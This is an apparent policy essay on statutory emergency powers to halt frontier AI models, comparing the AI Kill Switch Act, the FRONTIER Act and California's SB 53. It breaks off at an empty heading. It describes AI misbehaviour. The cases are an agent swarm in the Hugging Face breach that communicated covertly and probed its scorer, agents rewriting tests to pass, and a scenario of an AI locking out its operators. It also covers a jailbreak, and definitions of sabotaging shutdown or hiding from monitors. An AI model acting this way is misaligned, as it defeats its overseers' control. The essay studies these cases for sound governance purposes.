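Only a few companies build frontier models, and each gains when a rival's best product disappears. They also need government contracts and permits. An official with the power to stop a model could use that power, or merely mention it, to punish a critic or help a friend. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies already has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. Members of Congress from both parties had a similar worry in June. Duncan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that they asked whether Anthropic's competitors should expect the same restrictions.

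Supporters of a statute can reply that the favouritism has already happened without one. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had used procurement law to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. Anthropic's framework suggests requiring officials to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standard, with fast court review for any developer that thinks it has been singled out. In June, this requirement would have made officials explain why they took no action against GPT-5.5.

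Such a duty helps less when one developer is well ahead, since there is no equivalent model to compare. A statute can also make retaliation harder to prove. A commerce secretary who uses a law written for dangerous models can more easily claim to be doing his job than one who stretches an export rule. This is a good reason to make officials publish their evidence, or show it to a judge if it is secret.

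### Developers may share less about flaws

The June order began with a report from outside testers at Amazon. Developers who saw this may give outside testers less access, or write down fewer of their own doubts. Officials would then know less about the models they are supposed to control, and the standing power would make an emergency more likely.

The effect is plausible, but there is little evidence of its size. Anthropic promised after the June dispute to report serious jailbreaks quickly, so the government now hears more from that company, at least on paper. It is much harder to observe whether other developers have become more guarded.

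Compulsory disclosure is the obvious remedy, but its usefulness depends on the deadline and on which incidents it covers. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, which is a long time in an emergency. The definition mainly covers stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. It would probably not cover a jailbreak that a friendly tester finds before anybody misuses it.

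Aviation regulators take another approach. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. An AI law could waive fines in the same way, but developers mainly fear losing their product, and officials cannot promise to leave a dangerous model online. Officials could promise a developer that reports a flaw a short period to fix it before they order the model withdrawn, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

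### The shutdown itself may do damage

Banks, utilities and security teams increasingly rely on AI models. An order that stops a model also stops whatever depends on it, possibly during an attack that the model was helping to repel. So a shutdown might cause more harm than the danger it was meant to end. The Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, opens with a scenario in which an AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. The article argues that a kill switch would not solve this problem and would create new risks for critical infrastructure. It favors rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

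The concern about infrastructure has some support, since security teams lost access to Mythos in June. But a water company that cannot operate without one model is already at risk, because commercial services have outages and developers go bankrupt. It needs a fallback whether or not the government has an emergency power. Even a sensible fallback may not be enough, however, because an ordinary outage usually lasts hours and Fable was offline for nearly three weeks. Officials should therefore find out who depends on a model before they stop it, and exempt essential users where they safely can.

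CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* adds that a compulsory shutdown mechanism would attract attackers. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen. A researcher found a serious flaw in it the following year. Similarly, anyone who broke into a compulsory kill switch could turn off every service that used the model. Foreign governments might also avoid American AI agents if they knew the developer had to keep such a switch ready.

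The comparison is only partly convincing. The Clipper Chip exposed secrets, while a kill switch threatens availability, and the article concedes that the comparison has limits. A developer can already turn off a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June in under five hours, without any special mechanism. A law that lets officials order a developer to use its existing controls gives attackers no new way in. The objection is much stronger against a switch that officials could operate themselves, or one inside software that runs on customers' machines. Congress can let officials order shutdowns without requiring either kind of switch.

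### What licensing, courts, voluntary commitments and liability can do

Opponents of a standing power usually prefer another way of controlling dangerous models.

| Alternative | Who decides | Could it stop a model within a day? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | An agency, before release | Only if the agency can also suspend a licence immediately |
| Court injunction | A judge | Yes, if a law gives officials grounds to sue |
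| Voluntary commitment | The developer | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Liability | A court, after the harm | No |

Licensing deals with danger before the public is exposed to it. Under Amodei's plan, outside experts would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. Mark and Scher think an approval system is probably constitutional but would need a new act of Congress, and that federal rule-making may be too slow for AI. The politics are also difficult. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones resembling existing industry practice became law. Developers disagree too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator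 in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one.

Even a good licensing system would not remove the need for an emergency power. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, then grounded it by emergency order in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Testers will sometimes miss a flaw in an AI model too, as they did with Fable.

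Requiring a court injunction leaves the decision to an independent judge. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order on the day they receive a request, and without hearing the other side if the harm is imminent. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency could not impose anything itself and would have to sue. If catastrophe were imminent, the law could allow a provisional order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

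Another option in the framework would let the agency act only on a violation, such as a missing report, or on a finding of serious danger by the developer or its independent evaluator. Amazon's warning in June would not have met either condition. This limit would guard well against favouritism, but it is a poor fit for emergencies because it could leave officials waiting for an evaluator's report during an attack. A provisional order based on the government's own evidence, which a judge reviews within days, seems a better compromise.

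Voluntary commitments are the quickest to arrange. In October 2026 the White House and several leading developers released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which sets out a path towards self-regulation. Londono (2026) mostly welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thinks it leaves important questions open. An arrangement like this can handle most incidents, because most developers do not want their models to cause a disaster. It does not help when a developer believes its model is safe and officials disagree, which is what Anthropic's side says happened in June.

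Liability gives a developer a constant reason to be careful, even when no official has noticed a problem. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that it could restrain AI companies if legislators changed the law. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company that already faces damages larger than its total worth has nothing more to lose if they grow. Liability works best alongside the other methods, since a developer that expects to pay damages for an attack is more likely to withdraw a flawed model before anyone orders it to.

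Of these alternatives, only an injunction under a law that Congress has yet to write could reliably stop a model immediately if its developer refused. Such a law would itself be a standing emergency power, with a judge involved from the start. The practical choice is therefore more about how much officials can do before someone else has to agree than about whether to have a power at all.

### Disagreements about facts and about trust

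Several of these disputes are about facts, such as how fast an AI crisis would develop, how many essential services depend on a single model and whether developers have become more secretive since June. A government could learn a good deal about that dependence by asking utilities and banks, and it could run drills to find out how long an order takes to reach the right engineers. The size of the danger is also partly a factual question. In 2023, analysts at Americans for Prosperity called warnings of extinction far-fetched and objected to comparing AI with pandemics. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 make serious harm harder to dismiss, though they do not show that extinction is likely.

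Other disputes are about trust, and better evidence about AI will not settle them. Two people can agree that a model might help someone build a biological weapon and still disagree about whether to let a commerce secretary switch it off. Past conduct is relevant, but nobody knows who will hold the office when the power is used. Less trust is needed if the statute limits how long orders last and requires a judge's approval, but some is still needed because somebody has to make the first decision with incomplete evidence.

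Amodei and Americans for Prosperity agree more about emergency powers than their rhetoric suggests. Both want Congress to decide what government may do to AI developers, and both fear that officials will act arbitrarily. They differ mainly on whether the models are dangerous enough to justify accepting some of that risk.

Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 Politico poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted AI development to pause. Those answers show a demand for action, but they are poor evidence of support for an emergency power, because someone who wants every company to pause may not want one official to choose which company's model to take offline.

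## Defining what counts as an AI emergency

A badly worded trigger for emergency powers can leave officials powerless when they should act, or let them act when they should not. Even a simple stopping power, such as an escalator's stop button, has both problems. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell and became trapped at the foot of an escalator. People walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. But anyone can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden stop may injure riders.

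An escalator accident is visible, but when the suspected danger is a frontier model, people will disagree about whether anything is wrong at all. A company may also lose its main product if officials decide that something is. Drafters therefore have to specify in some detail what officials must find, and how sure they must be, before using emergency powers.

### What a trigger can measure

A legislature can require officials to wait until harm has occurred before they use emergency powers. That condition is easy to check and hard to abuse, and it works tolerably well for dangers that grow slowly. It works poorly for an epidemic, which would keep spreading after officials had shut down the AI model that helped start it. Letting officials act on imminent harm gives them a chance to prevent it, but they then have to predict it. An official who is keen to act can call almost anything imminent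 unless the statute limits how far in the future the predicted harm may be.

Legislators often set a numerical threshold for harm, such as ten deaths. A threshold stops officials from treating a small accident as a national crisis, but the count usually comes late. After the NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017, the shipping company Maersk took seven weeks to publish an estimate of its own losses, $200 million to $300 million. Officials who needed proof of $100 million in damage might have waited much of that time.

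A trigger can instead describe an event, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, so that officials can act before anyone has measured the damage. But a description loose enough to cover unfamiliar dangers will also cover trivial faults.

Drafters must also choose whether to base the trigger on a model's capabilities or its conduct. Capability tests give the earliest warning because a developer can run them before release. But a trigger based on capability alone would have treated Anthropic's Mythos as a permanent emergency, even though defenders valued it for finding software flaws. Bad conduct is better evidence that something has gone wrong, but a model may do nothing alarming before it helps someone carry out an attack such as poisoning a reservoir.

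A more useful test requires both a dangerous capability and the failure of a safeguard meant to contain it, such as a filter, a monitoring system or data-centre security. Mythos would not have met that test on its capabilities alone.

### How much evidence, and from whom

British ministers need only be "satisfied" that an emergency exists, whereas the Canadian cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that one does. The British standard suits the first hours of a crisis, but if it still applies a month later, officials have little reason to find out whether they were right.

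The source of the evidence matters as much as the amount, since a developer loses money by reporting that its own model is dangerous and a competitor may gain by saying so. One credible source may be enough for a short pause, but a long shutdown needs evidence from at least two sources that do not share an interest in the result.

Agreeing on definitions can take years, even in cybersecurity, a more familiar field than AI. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in June 2026 that there was still no settled definition of a serious incident. It also found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework attaches several duties to "severe risk" without defining the term. If a statute leaves an agency to define its trigger later, the trigger may still be undefined when the first crisis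 comes.

### What officials could have known about the Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of these choices so far, because the early evidence was partly wrong. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, the system involved a GPT model and one that OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face announced the intrusion first, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

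Two investigations published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, revised early accounts of a system that had strayed while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Perez's summary, the roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board. The outside investigators thought that the agents who joined the attack were mainly trying to understand the program that was scoring them, not to steal the answers.

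An AI system's actions, such as leaving its test environment or entering another company's computers without permission, make a better trigger for emergency powers than its goals or intentions, which may take experts weeks to work out. An official who had to decide in July would have been right that OpenAI's system had done both of these things, but wrong about the number of agents and what they were trying to do.

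### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus that month, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it in January, when his party takes control of the House.

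Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the bill's posted draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face announced the breach. The timing still made the bill look like a response to the breach, and its sponsors presented it that way. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) states that the bill addresses the problems caused by both the breach and the June dispute over Anthropic's models.

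The text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the order power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency. The secretary may use it after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
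- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the item with the casualty and damage figures requires that harm has occurred. The others let officials act on warning signs, which is sensible when the danger is a model that escapes control. If a model had disabled its monitoring inside a power company, the secretary could act before it caused an outage.

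The loss-of-control wording, however, is very broad. The bill gives examples such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights, but it does not limit the definition to them. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix software until it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead, it has pursued a goal nobody intended, which on a literal reading is a loss-of-control scenario. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, observes that current models cheat and do not hide it well. An official looking for such an incident at a large developer could probably find one most weeks.

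The secretary's order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a judge would be unlikely to uphold a shutdown over some rewritten tests. But this requirement doesn't limit when officials may act, so they could issue an order at any time against a developer with many minor incidents on file.

### Why the bill misses misuse and may miss new models

The words "has occurred" matter most when the danger comes from people rather than the model. If someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to plan a poisoning, the model is doing what its user asked. A lawyer could argue that the model is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but the bill's examples all concern systems that act against instructions or restrictions without permission. The safer reading is that misuse counts only once it has killed 10 people or done $100 million of damage.

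The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" outside the secretary's order power, in a part that requires CISA to consider making developers build graduated controls, from slowing a model down to shutting it off, for use when there is evidence of a credible risk of an incident. Developers might therefore have to be able to respond to a credible risk, but the secretary could not order them to do so. The order power is narrower than Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, suggested in the sponsors' announcement. He said the bill would empower the government to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

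The bill's coverage is also uncertain. An AI system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Its operator qualifies if it offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means all the company's large systems together, OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly covered. If it means the particular system that caused the trouble, the bill does not cover any model in the calendar year of its release. Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6 would not be covered in 2026, because they all came out that year and earned nothing in 2025.

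Judges would probably prefer the broader reading, since the narrower one would defeat the purpose of the bill. But a company with no large commercial product would not be covered under either reading. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a developer worth a reported $32 billion with almost nothing on its website. The post was criticising the revenue threshold in an earlier draft bill, but this bill has the same gap. Revenue is a reasonable way to spare small firms from paperwork but a bad way to decide whether a model is dangerous, because a developer may keep its most capable model for its own use.

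CISA could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and every year after that. The draft text does not let CISA decide which incidents count, although Roll Call reported that it would. The agency could therefore change which developers the law covers but not narrow the overly broad definition of loss of control.

The exclusion for testing also makes it unclear whether an incident that begins in a test and spreads beyond it can count as an emergency. An event counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Developers need some protection of this kind because they deliberately provoke bad behaviour to study it. But the Hugging Face breach began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended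 when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit, and that the agents were still trying to influence their scores. Congress could resolve this by excluding only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment.

### What California and the FRONTIER Act count as an incident

California's frontier model law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to report incidents but gives the state no emergency power to stop a model. On the day Lieu introduced his bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a broader bill, the U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which includes reporting duties and an emergency power for the commerce secretary. The table compares SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act with Lieu's bill, using the state law's text from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

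| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 | 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| Loss of control | Counts only if it kills or injures someone | Counts without any harm | Counts without any harm, outside testing |
| Stolen weights | Count only if someone dies or is injured | Count without any harm | Count only if the model itself gains access |
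| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days |
| When officials may order a stop | No such power | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | After a covered incident |

SB 53's definition provides weak early warning. If a foreign agency stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty under that definition to report the theft. The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement. It also starts the 72 hours when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait until it is certain. As first introduced, the bill would have displaced SB 53's reporting rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that, under a summary Trahan published on 19 November, the bill would keep more protective state laws, but the sponsors have not released new bill text.

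The FRONTIER Act sensibly sets a lower threshold for a report than for an order, since a report takes some staff time but an order can make a developer lose a product. The act also covers development and internal use, so the commerce secretary could act on a model that had earned no revenue. It applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whatever the developer's revenue. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for renting one AI chip, and 400 trillion useful operations a second, that much training would cost about $208 million. The AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold is therefore lower today, but if cloud prices fell, the same training would cost less and some powerful models could drop below that threshold.

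A threshold based on a fixed number of operations becomes less reliable as developers find ways to get more ability out of the same computation. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. If a future model could do what Mythos does with a tenth of the training computation, officials would have no way to apply the emergency power to it. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends letting them lower the threshold as well.

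### How soon is "imminent"?

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to harm on the scale in the table. Under these definitions, a risk can be present even if the harm is far off. For example, a model that might help someone make a biological weapon in two years' time could pose a risk today. The definition could therefore support an order against almost any model with dangerous abilities and imperfect safeguards, although the section's heading suggests a power for the last hours before a disaster.

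This may be partly deliberate, since a strict deadline would be hard to apply to a hidden danger. A better solution is to ask whether the harm is likely to happen before officials could prevent it by ordinary means, such as a lawsuit or a new regulation. The time limit would then vary with the danger. This test would cover an attack expected next week or a pathogen that someone may already be making, but not a general worry about the next generation of models.

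The bill is also unclear about help that people can get elsewhere. For weapons, it counts only assistance that is "not publicly available". In June, Anthropic found that other public models could write the same exploit code as Fable, so it could have argued that this help was publicly available. But another clause excludes information only if people can find it in a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. The government could cite that clause to argue that rival models do not count. That argument has merit, because otherwise each developer could excuse its own model by pointing to the others. But officials should have to explain how stopping one model would help if the rest stay online.

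The FRONTIER Act sets two standards of evidence. The secretary can issue a provisional order after a "preliminary determination", without a technical assessment. A final order requires a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. If the department has published relevant testing methods, it must apply them and attach the results. In June, the act would have allowed a quick pause, then required Lutnick to write down what Amazon's jailbreak could do. However, the department can avoid the testing requirement by not publishing any methods.

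Evidence of a catastrophic risk may not reach the secretary. The bill requires outside verifiers to tell the secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk, but only the largest developers must hire verifiers. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that this requirement covers about five companies. Reports from other developers go to an under secretary, who has no duty to pass them on.

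The trigger also determines whether officials can avoid the statute. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent some of the improvisation seen in June. But this rule applies only if officials act on those grounds. An official who cited foreign access, or a danger of 40 deaths instead of 51, could claim to be outside the statute and send another export-control letter. Lutnick gave no reason in June, and a developer who received a similar letter would have to prove the reason for it. The rule should cover any order to restrict a model because of its capabilities or safeguards, regardless of how serious the alleged danger is.

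### China's graded approach

China's system depends less on a single line between emergencies and other incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents, including model tampering and cyberattacks carried out with AI, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They divide emergency management into four phases: preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery.

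China's general emergency law grades warnings separately from damage already done. Local governments issue blue, yellow, orange or red warnings for many natural disasters, according to how urgent the danger is, how it is developing and how much harm it may do. This lets officials increase monitoring or prepare hospitals without first declaring a catastrophe. An AI law could work the same way. A developer might have to preserve its records after a suspicious test result, a confirmed jailbreak might justify restricting some accounts, and only a serious and immediate danger would justify a full shutdown.

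The comparison is limited because the AI guidelines advise companies and do not give officials detailed powers to shut down a frontier model. Zhang and colleagues write that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Chinese officials also have wide powers over companies under other laws, so a graded scale may do little to restrain them.

A separate voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI grades capabilities instead of incidents. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer adds safeguards and oversight. Crossing a "red line", for instance by making harmful biological agents easier to acquire, can lead to limits on further development or release. Grading capabilities is useful before a model goes on sale, when there is no conduct to judge. Before issuing an emergency order, officials would also need to know whether the safeguards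 around that capability were working.

American drafters have adopted only part of this approach. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the secretary choose between milder and harsher measures, and a FRONTIER Act order can restrict particular users or uses. But both bills require the same kind of incident or risk for the mildest order as for the harshest.

### What mistakes cost

A calculation with invented figures shows why different measures should have different triggers. Suppose a government office receives 20,000 reports of dangerous AI models, of which 100 (0.5%) are true. The office screens every report with a test that flags 90% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones.

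- Real dangers that set off an alert: 100 × 90% = 90
- Harmless reports that set off an alert: 19,900 × 5% = 995
- Chance that an alert is real: 90 ÷ 1,085 = about 8.3%

The test is fairly accurate, but about eleven out of twelve alerts are false because real dangers are rare among the reports. Whether officials should act on an alert depends on what acting costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose a real danger would cause $10 billion of harm. A full shutdown would cost $200 million and prevent half of it, while a three-day pause would cost $20 million and prevent a quarter.

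- Shutdown: $200 million ÷ $5 billion = 4%
- Three-day pause: $20 million ÷ $2.5 billion = 0.8%

The shutdown is worth its cost if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 4%, and the pause is worth its cost above 0.8%. At 8.3%, either is better than doing nothing. But officials who can order a pause should choose the shutdown only above 7.2%, because it costs $180 million more and, if the danger is real, averts another $2.5 billion of harm. Between 0.8% and 7.2%, the pause is the better choice.

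A pause also gives officials time to learn more. Suppose a second team, using a different method with the same accuracy, tests the model during the three days. If the second team also finds a danger, the chance that the danger is real rises to about 62%, which easily justifies a shutdown. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.9%, far too low for a shutdown and barely enough for another pause. The second test is much less informative if both teams tend to make the same mistakes.

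Milder measures can have lower triggers, provided they are mild in practice. A pause that officials renew every three days soon becomes as burdensome as a shutdown, so it should meet the same standard of evidence.

The results depend heavily on figures that nobody knows. If only 0.1% of the reports were real, an alert would have a 1.8% chance of being right, enough to justify a pause but not a shutdown. The share of harm averted matters just as much. If attackers could switch to another model and the shutdown averted less than 2% of the harm, it would not be worth $200 million even if the danger were certain. The June order had this weakness once Anthropic had shown that other models could do the same things as Fable.

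The calculation leaves out several things that would be hard to add. It treats deaths as an amount of money and ignores that the users who lose a service may not be the people the order protects. It assumes that officials are trying to reduce harm, when they may want to punish a company. It also treats each alert separately, although repeated false alarms would make developers and the public slower to respond to a real one. A legislature therefore should not put percentages into a statute, but it can still use the reasoning to decide which orders need strong evidence.

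### Five cases

The table applies the three American definitions to two events of 2026, two dangers that have not yet led to a known emergency, and a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

| Case | Order under the AI Kill Switch Act? | Order under the FRONTIER Act? | Reportable incident under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak report, June 2026 | No, since no covered incident had occurred | Possibly a provisional order, but a final one is doubtful | No |
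| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Unclear, because of the testing exclusion | Only if officials foresaw harm on a much larger scale | Perhaps, if the agents deceived their developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Possibly against the developer, but not against the thief | Only if someone dies or is injured |
| Evidence that a model gives serious help with a pathogen, before any harm | No | Yes, if the evidence is strong and the help is not publicly available | No |
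| Contract dispute over military use | No | No | No |

This comparison contradicts the sponsors' claim that the AI Kill Switch Act addresses both recent incidents. The Act would not have authorised the June order, because researchers had got around the safeguards and the model had not resisted anyone. It might have authorised an order after the Hugging Face breach, but only if the government's interpretation of "structured testing" had prevailed.

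The pathogen case is the most serious omission. Suppose independent biologists find that a publicly sold model can guide an untrained person past the mistakes that usually make pathogen projects fail, but the developer doubts the finding and keeps the model online. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could not act until people had died. Under the FRONTIER Act they could, though the developer might argue that the underlying facts are in textbooks. The better view is that sustained, personal guidance is help that a textbook does not provide.

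Both bills offer little help after model weights have been stolen. Even an order to lock down a data centre before a planned theft might fall outside the FRONTIER Act. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk mentions the "storage" of a model, but its emergency power covers only development, deployment and internal use. Adding storage to the emergency power would remove this doubt.

Every definition correctly excludes the contract dispute, because a developer that refuses to let the military use its model in a certain way has not created a danger that an order to stop the model would reduce. But neither bill would stop officials from threatening the company under procurement law, as the Pentagon did in February.

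### What a sound trigger needs

For a short pause, a legislature could require reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- A model above a set threshold of capability or compute, whether or not its developer has released it, has caused serious harm or is likely to do so before officials could prevent it by ordinary means.
- A safeguard, monitoring system or security measure that should prevent the harm has failed or is about to fail.
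- The order would substantially reduce the harm, given what people could do with other available models.

The statute should define serious harm by numbers of deaths or amounts of damage, and also by examples that officials can recognise early, such as a model breaking into another organisation's systems. Officials should use the numbers as a guide and not have to wait for a final count before acting. The definition should cover harm that people do with a model, harm that a model does on its own, and tests whose effects spread beyond the test environment.

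A longer or broader order should require evidence from a second, independent source and a written account of what the model did or could do, including any test results. If the evidence is secret, officials should still have to record it so that a judge can see it. If the danger comes from a few accounts or one function, officials should have to explain why restricting only those would not be enough.

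An order to supply a model needs a different trigger, because the model is not the source of the danger. In the example of the attack on water utilities, the model did not cause the attack and no safeguard failed. Officials should have to show that serious harm is happening or about to happen, that the particular model would help to reduce it, and that they cannot get similar help in time by agreement. A power to redirect compute should require officials to show the same things about the chips.

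The statute should also list circumstances that do not count as an emergency on their own, including a contract dispute, public criticism of the government and the release of a model more capable than its rivals. An official could still order a pause if a developer in one of those situations had a dangerous model with failed safeguards, but the order would have to be based on evidence about the model.

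## Who decides, for how long, and who reviews the order

A trigger defines an emergency, but someone still has to decide that one has begun. American regulators of aircraft, railways and banks already make such decisions at short notice, and their procedures have been used far more than any in the AI bills.

### How regulators stop aircraft, trains and banks

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another crashed off Indonesia. China grounded the model the next day and the European Union a day later. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis to do the same. On 13 March it received better satellite tracking of the flight and evidence from the wreckage, which together suggested a link between the crashes. Its acting administrator signed a grounding order that day. The order had no end date and lasted 20 months.

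In July 2013 a parked oil train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Four weeks later the US Federal Railroad Administration issued an emergency order. Oil trains could keep running, but a railway could no longer leave them unattended on main lines unless it had adopted a safety plan and notified the agency of it. The statute behind the order requires any emergency order to describe the unsafe condition and explain how a railway can obtain relief. If a railway asks for a review and nobody completes it within 30 days, the order lapses unless the transportation secretary states in writing that the emergency still exists.

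Banking regulators can close and sell a failing bank overnight. Early on Monday 1 May 2023, California's regulator closed First Republic Bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sold it to JPMorgan Chase. First Republic's 84 branches opened that morning under the new owner. But under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, if one of the largest financial companies objects to a takeover, the treasury secretary must first ask a federal court for approval. The court holds a secret hearing and has 24 hours to rule. No treasury secretary has yet used that procedure.

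| | Aircraft | Railways | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The FAA's opinion that air safety requires immediate action | An inspection, test or investigation that reveals a hazard of death, injury or serious environmental harm | Examiners' findings and the bank's own accounts |
| Notice | None required | None beforehand, but the order must explain the hazard | Usually none to the public, though managers often know |
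| Review | A petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days | A hearing afterwards, with a 30-day limit | A lawsuit within 30 days for a national bank, usually too late to undo a sale |

### Who finds the facts

Officials who deal with AI depend much more on what a developer or its rivals tell them than bank examiners or railway inspectors do. Examiners see a bank's accounts for years before it fails, and inspectors can walk along the track. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) complains that the June order depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". He proposes that Congress create an independent review agency around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The agency would examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. If a serious threat emerged later, it would have 72 hours to review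 the evidence.

Three days is very little time to test a frontier model. Rasser argues that the agency would only have to check a particular claim against results it already had from the earlier review. That is reasonable for a jailbreak, because testers can enter the same prompts and check the responses. It would have worked less well after the Hugging Face breach, when outside investigators needed about five weeks to correct the early account. The agency would also need more people. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, against an estimated $84 million a year for a properly equipped centre.

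The FAA had certified the 737 MAX and was the last major regulator to ground it, which suggests that an agency that has approved an AI model may be slow to admit it missed something. It may also overreact to protect its reputation. Someone outside the agency should therefore confirm the danger before a shutdown lasts long.

Private auditors are the obvious candidates, but developers usually choose and pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. California's expert panel suggests that state officials might assign auditors instead. The supply of auditors should grow in any case, because the White House has given frontier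 developers until 31 December to hire external ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

Hashim and colleagues also describe a new federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside the companies, the closest equivalent to bank examination. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, while the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. So for more than a year, the secretary might be able to halt a model without evaluators in place to judge it.

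### Who signs the order

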